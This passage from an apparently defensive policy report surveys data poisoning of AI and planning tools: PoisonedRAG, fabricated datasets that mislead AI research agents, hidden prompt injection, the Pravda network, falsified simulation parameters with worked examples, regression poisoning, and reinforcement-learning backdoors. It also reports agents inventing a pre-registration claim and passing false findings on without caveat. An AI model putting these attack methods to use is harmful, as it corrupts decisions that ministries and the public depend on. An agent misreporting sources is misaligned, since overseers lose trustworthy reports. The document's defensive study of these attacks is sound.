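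Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out what a planted document has to achieve. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) Call the store *D*, the planted texts *Γ*, the question *Q* and the attacker's preferred answer *R*. The software picks a set of passages *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *Γ*) from the combined store, and the attack succeeds if

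LLM(*Q*; *E*(*Q*; *D* ∪ *Γ*)) = *R*.

A planted text can affect the model's output only if the software fetches it as part of *E*, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. The text must also lead the model to answer *R*, which they call the generation condition. They check the generation condition by giving the model the planted text alone, because they reason that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

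The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question scores very high but contains no answer, while a convincing false report may be worded too differently from the question to score well. The team therefore wrote each text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the false answer in ordinary prose.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou and colleagues ran their main test on a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, using 100 factual questions, such as who runs a certain company. They planted five texts per question, without seeing the store or having access to the retrieval software or the model. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions with either Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4, though when the researchers read GPT-4's answers themselves, they counted 92%. Without an attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% correctly. Across eight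 models and three stores, the largest with 8.8 million passages, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

Simpler attacks that met only one condition rarely worked. The software always fetched texts that just repeated the question, but they produced the attacker's answer in only 3% of cases. Strings of characters optimised to force the answer succeeded in 2% of cases, because the software never fetched them.

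The 97% is less alarming than it looks, because the software retrieved five passages for each question and the attacker had planted five. On average, 96% of the retrieved passages came from the attacker, so the model seldom received a genuine one that contradicted the false ones. The experiment shows that a model will answer from the material it gets, but not how it would answer if it got one false report and four true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to that case, because it allows the attacker only one text per question. It reports better results than earlier attacks.

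Zou and colleagues found that rewording the question or looking for oddly written passages did not stop their attack, PoisonedRAG, which is unsurprising when the planted passages are fluent. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) report in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that filtering the passages brought performance close to that of an unpoisoned system. But they designed the filter against PoisonedRAG, and an attacker who knew about it could write different texts to try to evade it.

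What these results mean for planning is less clear. The models in Zou and colleagues' tests date from 2023, each question had one correct answer, and the attacker knew the questions in advance. Newer work often keeps the same conditions. For example, *Divide and Doubt* (2026) plants passages for chosen questions in two of the same Wikipedia stores. A planner, by contrast, might ask for a comparison of three ports. The answer would draw on many facts, and an outsider would have to guess the question.

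### False datasets and honest analysts

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested a less targeted attack, in which the attacker does not know the question or where the tool will look. They used AI research agents, which search the internet for their own sources, and planted whole datasets instead of passages. A ministry that asks such an agent to study immigration and birth rates is in much the same position as the researchers in this experiment.

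The team started from real data on five topics: immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars in California, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic they made two false versions, one to overturn what the real data supported and one to exaggerate it. The real data show no strong correlation between immigration and fertility, but one false version showed a very strong negative correlation and the other a very strong positive one. Both came with a description file containing arguments for invented social theories. The real Philadelphia data end in mid-2018, so the team added fabricated records up to the end of 2024.

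The researchers uploaded the datasets to four platforms where scientists share data. To keep false data off the open internet, they used private repositories and altered the platforms' responses so that the repositories appeared public to the agents. One author made the false data, and another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each ran every combination of topic, false version and three wordings of the request five times, which made 450 runs.

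The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of runs. In just under 50% of runs, false findings reached the final report without a caveat, and in another 10% they appeared with a caveat or some doubt about the data. Gemini reported false findings without a caveat in 62% of runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%. The attack worked equally well in both directions.

The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). They attributed it to poor method or a reporting error in 23 of those runs, and identified manipulation in the other four. Some agents made the false data look more trustworthy. One wrote that the study behind a false dataset was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had published their plan before collecting data, although nothing in the files supported this. Others had also downloaded the genuine dataset but criticised its methods based on the false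 one's description file, so fetching more sources doesn't necessarily correct the error.

### What protected the other runs

Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that the attack's success probably depended more on retrieval than on reasoning. Agents asked for a critical analysis downloaded the false data in 77% of runs, compared with 91% for a bare one-sentence request, but they were not reliably better at detecting it. An agent could miss the planted dataset because it searched for the single word "fertility" and got too many results to notice it, or because it searched for a long, exact phrase and got too few.

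Luck of this kind protected far more runs than suspicion did. The agents never downloaded the false data in 71 runs, and they recognised manipulation in four. However, in a larger group of about 112 runs, the agents downloaded the data but produced no false findings. Most often they seem to have judged the data unsuitable for their method, for example too weak for a causal analysis, and in some cases they dropped it because it had not been peer-reviewed. Ordinary strictness about methods therefore probably prevented more false findings than failed searches did. The effect of the critical wording supports this, since it cut downloads by 14 percentage points but false conclusions by 35.

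A policy analyst can't rely on an agent's clumsy search to miss a false dataset, because a better search may find it. Improving the search tools could therefore make this attack more effective. An attacker can also push a dataset up the rankings. Three of the four platforms count downloads by a dataset's own owner, which makes its popularity easy to fake. An attacker who knows which methods a ministry favours can also fabricate data to suit them.

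In the Philadelphia and hiring examples, the false data covered the years after the genuine records stopped. Policy analysts most want figures for those years, but they have the least genuine data to check them against. When a statistics office publishes late, an attacker could fill the same kind of gap with false figures.

The 84% may be somewhat high because the team told the agents to try the team's own search tool first, though agents in spot checks looked for datasets without being told to. All five topics were social questions on which experts disagree, and agents might resist false data better in a field with more settled facts. An AI model graded the runs, and its grades agreed well with those of a human who had graded 45 of them.

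The team tested possible remedies in a second set of runs. Agents told to behave like a rigorous scientist still reported false findings without caveat in 17% of runs. When the agents also had to check each dataset's origin and consistency in five ways, none of 150 runs produced a false finding without caveat, but about 9% still produced one with a caveat or some doubt. The checks wrongly rejected genuine data in three runs. The strongest warning sign was disagreement with other datasets on the same subject, but an attacker could weaken it by planting several datasets that agree with one another.

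### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because the model receives the tool's own instructions, the planner's question and the fetched passages as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. It may therefore follow one that an attacker has put in a document. The attacker can hide the instruction in white letters on a white page or in a part of the file that nobody opens, because the software extracts text whether or not a reader would see it.

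Prompt injection can change a tool's advice without introducing false information. A port operator's brochure might contain an instruction for the model to rank that operator's port first, or to leave a rival out of the comparison. Every figure in the answer could still be correct, so an officer who checked the figures would find nothing wrong. By contrast, someone can disprove a false memo about broken cranes by inspecting the cranes.

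Zou and colleagues compared their own attack with prompt injection, using planted texts that contained instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. These texts succeeded in 62%, 71% and 93% of cases in the three stores, always less often than the false passages. In two of the stores, the software also fetched them less often. They are easier to catch because a detector can look for instructions in the text. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such detectors worked very well.

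Such a detector would have found nothing in the datasets that Gyevnár and colleagues planted, because they contained false figures and misleading descriptions but no hidden instructions. If an agency screens its documents only for prompt injection, false information in them can still mislead its tools. Injection is more flexible, though, because an attacker can use it to make a tool take actions, such as sending out secrets.

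### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is probably the largest known attempt to plant material where AI tools will find it. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (2026), Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, count nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025, all repeating the same 115 false claims.

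The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the network targets AI tools. It publishes far more than any human audience could read. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but this is one man's boast. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic, writes only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

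Measurements of the effect differ widely. Sadeghi and Blachez describe NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The chatbots debunked the claims in about 48% of answers, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

A month later, a university team reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025). They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeatedly and from two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the citation to support the claim, and about a third of the rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports. The team criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to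 get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Their figure is easier to trust because their prompts and scoring are public, but they call the study preliminary.

All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow prompts about details that mainstream news had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which a search engine has little reliable material to return, and argue that this explanation fits better than deliberate manipulation. The two explanations are compatible, however, because an attacker can choose a subject that nobody else covers, or invent one. The team concedes that someone may create a data void on purpose, and Lawfare describes how fringe sites do this by repeating the same terms until AI systems draw on them. Data voids are a serious weakness for a planning tool,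 because few reliable sources cover details such as the depth of a minor harbour.

Two audits from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude on pro-Kremlin falsehoods. In three of 20 answers to typical users' prompts, it repeated the falsehoods and cited Russian state-affiliated media. In one case it confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they crossed a river to escape the draft, although Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths on all the country's borders in four years. With only 20 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so the audit weakly supports NewsGuard's claim of a sharp deterioration.

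The think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, a fake human rights organisation under American and EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers from five companies' models treated the organisation's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52% rejected them. In a further 30.9%, the models discussed the subject without telling the reader about the sanctioned source. OpenAI replied that the model Demos tested was never part of the public ChatGPT and is now retired. Demos attributes the operation's success partly to hundreds of small technical details that made its site look genuine to software. A growing industry sells similar services to brands that want chatbots to mention them, and Demos warns that a state could easily use the same methods.

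These percentages show that published falsehoods sometimes reach the answers of commercial chatbots without anyone breaking into a computer. They do not measure how often a ministry's own tool would repeat a falsehood, because the researchers chose prompts about known false claims.

A tool's operator can block the network's sites, though DFRLab points out that this option doesn't exist for text a model has already learned from. But the list of sites keeps growing. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab also found the network's pages cited as sources in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to posts, so a claim can reach a tool through a site that nobody would block.

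### Are closed document stores safe?

The public cannot write to a classified document store, which protects it against flooding. An outsider cannot push six million articles onto a secret network, or question the tool to find out whether a planted document has worked.

But a classified store still takes in outside information. To compare three ports, a tool needs weather forecasts, shipping records, satellite images and news, much of it from commercial suppliers or the open web. The best-known rules for secret systems, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalised in the 1970s, stop people from reading above their clearance and from copying secrets down to a less secret level. Because these rules exist to protect confidentiality, they do not stop information from moving up to a more secret level, so a false harbour report can enter the store as easily as a true one.

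Planted text may lose the signs of where it came from before it reaches the tool. Suppose an analyst reads a Wikipedia article that relies on a Pravda page and puts two sentences from it into an assessment. The assessment gets a classification marking and an official author, and the retrieval software later fetches it as an internal document. A list of blocked websites won't keep those sentences out, because the assessment has no web address to block.

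A store's size offers little protection either. Zou and colleagues succeeded against stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages, because success depends on how many genuine documents closely match the question. A secret store can also be a data void on some subjects. A headquarters may hold thousands of reports on a major naval base but only three on a small commercial port. If the software fetches five documents about that port, two planted ones could both be among them.

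The attacker's ignorance of the question is a better protection, though probably only a partial one. When Zou and colleagues left out the part of their false passages that copied the question's wording, the passages still succeeded in 57%, 69% and 100% of cases in the three stores. But they had written the passages for those particular questions, and an outsider who knows only that a headquarters cares about a certain coast would presumably do worse.

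An insider does not have this difficulty. Zou and colleagues mention that an employee could plant texts in an organisation's private store, and someone on a planning staff knows which questions are coming. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that planted content can keep affecting answers across many questions and sessions, so an insider could upload a document in peacetime and it might still be there when a crisis begins.

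Mixing sources also makes a false document harder for a human to notice. An officer who reads a secret survey, a commercial shipping feed and a news article separately can judge how far to trust each one. A tool may merge them into one fluent paragraph, where a sentence from the news article looks as authoritative as one from the survey. Digital signatures can show who issued each document, but they help the officer only if the tool shows which document each sentence came from.

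## How do false numbers change a simulation's result?

An attacker can change a simulation's result without touching its code by falsifying a number it uses, such as the capacity figure in the example of the three ports. The program reads these numbers from separate files every time it runs, so a security check that compares the program with the developers' original copy will find no difference.

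Parameters are usually stored in a table or database that many scenarios share, so one altered value affects every run that uses it. Starting conditions, such as the position of each unit or the number of free beds in each hospital, come from reports that staff update constantly, so a false update is easy to miss. A scenario file lists the forces, their tactics and the timetable. Changing it so that enemy reinforcements arrive two days late can make a weak plan look strong.

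The historical records that analysts use to estimate the parameters are a less obvious target. An attacker who alters them does not have to break into the simulation, because the analysts will calculate the false parameter themselves and load it as usual.

### A 5% error that reverses a battle

This example uses invented figures and Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out in the 1910s. Simulations such as AFSIM are far more detailed, but a reader can check this example by hand.

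Side A starts with *A* units and side B with *B* units. In each period, every unit of A destroys *a* enemy units on average, and every unit of B destroys *b*. Each side's losses therefore depend on how many enemies are still firing:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*.

As the battle goes on, *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same rate, 2*abAB*, so the difference between them stays constant. Side A therefore wins if *aA*² is greater than *bB*² at the start. A side's size affects the result more than its effectiveness does, because the formula squares size.

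Suppose *A* is 1,000, *B* is 800, *a* is 0.010 and *b* is 0.015. Then *aA*² is 10,000 and *bB*² is 9,600, so side A wins. When side B has no units left, 0.010 × *A*² equals the difference of 400, so side A has 200 survivors. Raising *b* by 5%, to 0.01575, increases *bB*² to 10,080, and side B wins with about 71 units left.

A planner on side A who used the false figure would call off an attack that would have succeeded. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the true value is 0.01575 and someone lowers the stored one to 0.015, the simulation shows side A winning with a fifth of its force left, but side A loses its whole force in the real attack.

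The attacker may not need access to the stored value. Suppose analysts calculate *b* as the mean of 400 records of past engagements, centred on 0.015. An attacker who changes 20 typical records to 0.030 raises the mean to

(380 × 0.015 + 20 × 0.030) / 400 = 0.01575.

In fact 17 records would be enough, because B wins as soon as *b* passes 0.015625.

### Averages that resist a few false records

The mean is easy to move because every record affects it in proportion to its size. The median is the middle value when the records are in order, so it depends only on how many records lie on each side. Suppose the genuine records follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the attacker changes 20 randomly chosen records to 0.030, the median rises only to about 0.0151, and A still wins the simulation with about 178 survivors.

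A trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. Analysts discard a fixed share of the highest and lowest records and average the rest. If they drop the top and bottom 5%, they remove all 20 false records and 20 genuine low ones, and the result is about 0.0152. But trimming removes only 20 high records, so if the attacker changes 60, 40 false records remain. The median can withstand more, since an attacker has to control nearly half the records to move it to any value they choose.

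Neither method helps if the attacker raises every record by 5%. The median also rises by 5%, to 0.01575, and B wins. An attacker could do this with a single edit to a conversion factor in the program that prepares the records. The records would still agree with one another, so no statistical method that uses only these records could find the change. Analysts would have to compare the records with something the attacker did not reach, such as an older copy or results from a test range.

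A competent attacker would have reason to spread the change over many records. The 20 records at 0.030 lie more than seven standard deviations above the rest, so even a crude check for unusual values would find them. Raising 100 records by 20% each increases the mean by the same 5%, and few of the altered values would look unusual, but the attacker needs wider access to do this.

### Plans near a tipping point

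The 5% error reverses the battle's result only because the two sides are almost equal. If A had 1,500 units, the same error would cut its survivors from 1,136 to 1,114, which is too small a difference to change a commander's plan. The stored value of *b* would have to more than double before B won. False numbers are therefore most likely to mislead planners near a tipping point, where a small change in an input reverses the result. Staff are also most likely to want a simulation for these close decisions, because they can't easily tell which plan is better without one.

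Simulations used in civil planning also have tipping points. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if the average is below one. If the true figure is 1.03, lowering the stored value by 5% gives 0.98, and the simulation shows the outbreak dying out when it is actually growing.

Sensitivity analysis finds these points. In its simplest form, an analyst changes one input at a time, runs the simulation again and notes how far the input can move before the preferred plan stops being the best. The Lanchester example gives these results:

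| Input | Stored value | Tipping point | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side A's starting units | 1,000 | 979.8 | −2.0% |
| Side B's starting units | 800 | 816.5 | +2.1% |
| Effectiveness of A's units (*a*) | 0.010 | 0.0096 | −4.0% |
| Effectiveness of B's units (*b*) | 0.015 | 0.015625 | +4.2% |

Reversing the result takes only half as large an error in the force numbers as in the effectiveness figures, because the formula squares the force numbers. Side B could do it with 17 decoys that A's scouts count as real units. An analyst with time for only one check should therefore recount the enemy's units rather than recheck 400 old records.

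However, changing one input at a time can make a result look more reliable than it is. A 1% error in any single input would not reverse this battle, but B wins if all four inputs are wrong by 1% in its favour. Analysts therefore vary all the inputs together, usually by drawing thousands of random combinations from plausible ranges and counting how often each side wins. An attacker would push every input in the same direction, which random draws rarely do. Analysts can cover this case with a separate run that sets every input to its least favourable plausible value.

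Sensitivity analysis helps when a number is false, even though it can't show that the number is false. Suppose the attacker has already raised *b* to 0.01575. The analyst sees that B wins but that a fall of only 0.8% in *b* would reverse the result, which is a good reason to check where *b* came from. To hide how close the result is, the attacker would have to move *b* much further from its true value, which would make the change easier to find in the records. The analysis is equally useful to an intruder who can read the simulation's files, because it shows which number is most worth changing.

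### Wrong doses from poisoned records

Analysts often estimate parameters by regression instead of taking a plain average. A regression finds the formula that best predicts one number from several others, such as a truck's fuel use from its load, the slope and the temperature. Ordinary linear regression gives each input a weight and chooses the weights that minimise the mean squared error,

(1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²,

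where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction for record *i* and *y*ᵢ is the recorded value. Because of the squaring, a record ten times as far from the prediction counts a hundred times as much, so a few false records can pull the whole formula towards them.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. One of their datasets came from patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The regression predicts each patient's dose from demographic details, genes and other medicines. Too high a dose causes bleeding and too low a dose allows clots.

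Their strongest attack searches for the false records that do the most damage. It adds false records, retrains the regression, measures the error on clean data, adjusts the false records in whichever direction increases that error, and repeats. When false records made up 20% of the training data for LASSO, a form of regression that ignores inputs of little value, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. With 8% false records, the predicted dose still changed by 75% for half of the patients.

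The attacker in those tests knew the training data. When Jagielski and colleagues designed the false records using a different sample of similar data, the attack usually did about as much damage. Keeping its records secret therefore gives a government limited protection if an adversary has similar ones, as it might for weather, disease or the performance of widely exported weapons.

Writers on national security sometimes describe this study loosely. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists it among real-world cases of poisoning and says that "small, targeted changes" can misdirect clinical models. But the study was a laboratory experiment, and nobody altered a dosing system that doctors used. The attack also poisoned a fifth of the data, which is not a small share, and it aimed to increase errors in general rather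 than for certain patients.

A follow-up study, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020), better supports the claim about small changes. Because 59 contributors assembled the warfarin dataset, each supplying about 1.7% of it on average, the researchers tested an attacker who controls 2% of the records and has not seen the others. Across seven kinds of regression, the median increase in error was 29%, and the share of patients whose predicted dose fell within 20% of the correct one dropped by about 21%. Many government datasets also combine small contributions from dozens of hospitals, regions or allied forces, and a single dishonest contributor could do this kind of damage.

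### TRIM and its limits

Jagielski and colleagues also designed a defence, called TRIM, which adapts the trimmed mean to regression. It fits the formula to a random selection of records, then measures how far every record lies from the formula's prediction. It keeps the records that fit best, refits the formula to those alone, and repeats until the selection stops changing. In their tests, TRIM kept the error within 1% of the error of a regression trained on clean data. They proved a limit on the damage, but only for the best possible selection of records, which TRIM does not always find.

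Older methods did much worse against the same attack. Huber regression counts a large error in proportion to its size instead of its square, which should reduce the influence of outlying records. On a set of house prices, it more than tripled the error compared with using no defence. Statisticians designed such methods for accidental mistakes in data, which tend to stand out, whereas the attack produced false records that resembled genuine ones.

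Yet when Müller and colleagues tested seven methods, Huber regression was the only one that the poison hardly affected, with error rising by less than 1%. This is probably because their attack took genuine records and moved the dose to the opposite end of the plausible range, which creates the large, obvious errors that Huber regression handles well. Success against one kind of poison is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work against another, especially if the attacker is more careful.

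TRIM also requires the analyst to specify how many records to discard. Jagielski and colleagues supplied the correct number in their tests, but nobody would know it in practice. Müller and colleagues poisoned 4% of three datasets and tried guesses from 0 to 10%. Accuracy fell when the guess was too low, because false records stayed in, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded genuine ones. Their improved version, iTrim, searches for the right share automatically and did better than TRIM across 26 datasets.

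Discarding the records that fit worst is risky for planners, because the rare event they most need to prepare for may be among them. A once-in-a-century flood looks like an error beside thirty ordinary years. TRIM also relies on genuine records agreeing with one another while the false ones disagree, so it would miss the 5% change to every record in the Lanchester example.

### Forecasts

Regression methods also produce forecasts. Müller and colleagues mention cash forecasting and power supply management among the uses attackers might target. Attacks on forecasting models go back to at least 2016. That year, according to Jagielski and colleagues, researchers poisoned autoregressive models, which predict the next value in a series from the most recent ones.

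Such models can magnify an error. In another invented example, a hospital region admitted 1,000 patients last week and 1,000 this week. A very simple forecast, which assumes that the same rate of change will continue, predicts 1,000 admissions in three weeks' time. If someone removes 50 of last week's admissions from the records, admissions appear to have grown by about 5.3% in a week (1,000/950), and the forecast rises to about 1,166. A 5% error in one old figure therefore leads managers to prepare about 17% too many beds. Real forecasting systems use longer series and several sources of data, which reduces the effect.

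Unlike battle simulations, forecasts can soon be checked against real events. Three weeks later, the managers can count the patients. They may blame the error on drift, but they will know that the forecast was wrong. Nobody can check the value of *b* for a war that has not happened, so a false value could stay in a military database for years. An adversary therefore has more to gain from poisoning a seasonal flood plan or a war plan than a weekly admissions forecast.

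### Backdoors in simulated opponents

Some simulations need an opponent that reacts to what the planner does. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over millions of attempts, training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to a high total reward. The total is usually

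*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …,

where *γ* is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count a little less. A developer might train a simulated enemy by rewarding it for the ground it takes.

An attacker who alters the rewards or observations during training can plant a backdoor. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, describe their attack as the first of this kind on agents built with neural networks. They trained agents to play six Atari video games and added a small patch to the corner of the screen in some training frames. In those frames, the attack set the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and to −1 otherwise. Altering about 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough to plant the backdoor. The trained agents played normally until the patch appeared, and then played badly. A weaker version of the attack changed only the observations and rewards,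 which an outsider could do by supplying the training environment.

A fixed bonus can be too small to change what the agent learns. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 in every later step by ignoring the trigger. With *γ* at 0.99, those later rewards are worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, which outweighs a bonus of 1 for obeying. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, solved this by waiting until each attempt had finished, estimating the value of the later rewards, and subtracting it from the reward at the poisoned step, so that only the bonus mattered. Their attack succeeded 100% of the time in six environments, including simulated driving and bitcoin trading, and the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal performance. TrojDRL's method, without its option to change the agent's actions, succeeded 57% of the time on the task of merging into motorway traffic.

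The subtraction can be very large, which makes the attack easy to catch. In one Atari game, genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the two attacks produced values from −5 to +6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that a one-line check rejecting any reward outside the possible range would expose both attacks. Many training programs already force rewards into a fixed range for other reasons, and the older attacks often fail in those programs.

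The same paper introduces Q-Incept, an attack that passes the check. It alters the stored record of what the agent did. When the agent has taken an action that turned out well, the attacker adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with one the attacker has chosen. The agent then learns that the chosen action leads to good results whenever the trigger is present. Rathbun and colleagues tested Q-Incept on CAGE Challenge 2, a simulation in which an agent defends a computer network, with "do nothing" as the chosen action. With rewards restricted to their normal range and 1% of the steps poisoned, SleeperNets succeeded 0.06% of the time, TrojDRL 5.6% and Q-Incept 93%. When half as many steps were poisoned, Q-Incept's success rate fell to 31%.

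All these attacks need access to the training data or the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs neither, which a supplier of simulation software could carry out. The altered simulator occasionally shows the agent the trigger. If the agent then does anything other than the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores its commands for several steps and carries out random actions instead. These almost always lead to poor results, so the agent learns from its genuine rewards to take the chosen action when it sees the trigger. With 1% of steps poisoned, this worked 92% to 98.5% of the time in three simulated movement tasks. The trigger in those tasks was an artificial signal added to the agent's observations. The team also used triggers that a camera could see, and the backdoor still worked when they moved the agents to physical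 robots. One robot that was supposed to deliver a ball to a table turned sharply and crashed.

Here the attack is in the simulator's code, so inspecting the code could reveal it. Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly, and they recommend simulators whose code the buyer can read. They warn that even then the malicious code may look innocent, because honest developers also add random disturbances to make agents more robust. Replacing the simulator would not by itself repair an agent already trained in it.

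### A trigger that the planner sets off

In a wargame, a movement would be a more suitable backdoor trigger than a patch in the corner of a screen. *BACKDOORL* (2021) showed that in a competitive game, one player's sequence of moves can trigger a backdoor in the other player and make it lose. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) also used movement patterns as triggers, in an attack through the software supply chain, and extended the attack to a four-player game.

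An adversary could use a backdoor to influence which plan a staff chooses. Suppose the adversary has prepared a defence on its northern flank and wants a headquarters to attack there. It plants a backdoor in the simulated enemy so that the enemy collapses whenever the staff's forces move north in a certain way. The staff tries several options, and the northern one wins every time. The planners trigger the backdoor themselves by trying the plan, so no outsider has to send a signal. Running the same options against a second simulated opponent from a different developer would be a good test, since the two are unlikely to share a backdoor.

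An attacker can also corrupt an agent in several ways. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one attack that hides in a component of the training software and another that edits the finished agent's parameters directly, without any training data. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence that works while the agent is running, lists earlier attacks that poison stored records of past play. A military developer who trained a simulated enemy on the logs of old wargames would be vulnerable to these attacks. *BehaviorGuard* also cites an attack in which one corrupted agent disrupts a whole team of clean ones.

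These experiments still differ greatly from the northern flank example. In most of them, the backdoor produces one fixed action, such as "move right" or "accelerate". Making a simulated army collapse convincingly would take a long series of linked decisions, and officers might notice if it simply stopped moving. The attacks' success rates also vary a lot between tasks. Q-Incept succeeded every time in four Atari games but only 62% of the time on motorway merging, even with 10% of the steps poisoned.

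Very little public research covers the systems that headquarters use. Park and colleagues note that secrecy limits the technical details and test results available for tools that generate courses of action, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the tools work, let alone how well they would resist an attack. Hershkovitz lists "simulation and wargaming environments" among research gaps, but the phrase may refer to games that would help officials practise for poisoning rather than games that have been poisoned. CAGE Challenge 2 is the closest of these experiments to a military simulation, but it models a computer network under attack, with no terrain, supplies or troops. Defence ministries may have run their own tests on wargames, but they would have good reason not to publish the results.

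## How far can checks on the origin and content of data go?

Suppose a survey company sends the headquarters a file of port records that gives a figure of 600 tonnes a day for the first port. Several people and programs will handle the file before a model is trained on it. Hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs can together show whether anyone changed it on the way.

### From the supplier to the trained model

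A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the code has 64 characters however long the file is. If someone changes 600 to 480 in the file, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. So if the headquarters calculates the same hash as the company did, it has the same file.

This check fails if an attacker can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature solves this problem. The company keeps a long secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Its software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and the headquarters uses the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Only someone with the private key could have made a signature that passes.

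A valid signature doesn't show that a file is current. An intruder could replace this year's file with last year's, which also has a valid signature. An append-only log exposes the swap because it lists every version in order, and people can add entries but not edit them. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An administrator who controlled the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash, so someone outside the administrator's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

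When the company's file arrives, the headquarters checks the signature and logs the hash. An analyst then removes duplicates and converts units. This changes the hash, so the analyst signs the new version and logs it with the program that made the changes. Before training, the training software compares the data with the latest approved entry and stops if they differ. Afterwards, the developers sign the model file and log its hash next to the data's hash. An investigator who later doubts the model can follow the entries back to the company and find the step at which 600 became 480.

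The link between the data and the model is the weakest, because the log records only the developer's claim to have trained the model on that data. To confirm the claim, someone would have to repeat the training with the same data order and random numbers, and get an identical file. This would take as much computing as the original training. An agency could do this for a small model of its own, but not for a large commercial one.

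### A signed figure can still be false

If someone bribes the surveyor to write 480, the company signs a false figure and every later check succeeds. The same happens if an intruder alters the company's database before it signs the file. Eight countries' cyber agencies acknowledge this limit in guidance on AI supply chains. According to the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre's edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, hashes and signatures compare data only with its source and do not cover "modifications made to the data prior to publishing".

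A signature may even make a false figure more persuasive, because a busy officer can easily take "verified" to mean "correct". The signature does reduce the number of people who could have falsified the data, since an attacker needs access to the company's records or its private key. The headquarters needs independent evidence to find out whether the figure is true. For example, if shipping records show that the port cleared 590 tonnes yesterday, its capacity cannot be 480 tonnes a day.

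### The guidance of 2025 and 2026

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI data security in May 2025 with the U.S. National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI, and the British and New Zealand cyber agencies. The guidance is mainly for government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and it divides the risks into three areas: the data supply chain (data that others collect or prepare), maliciously modified data, and drift.

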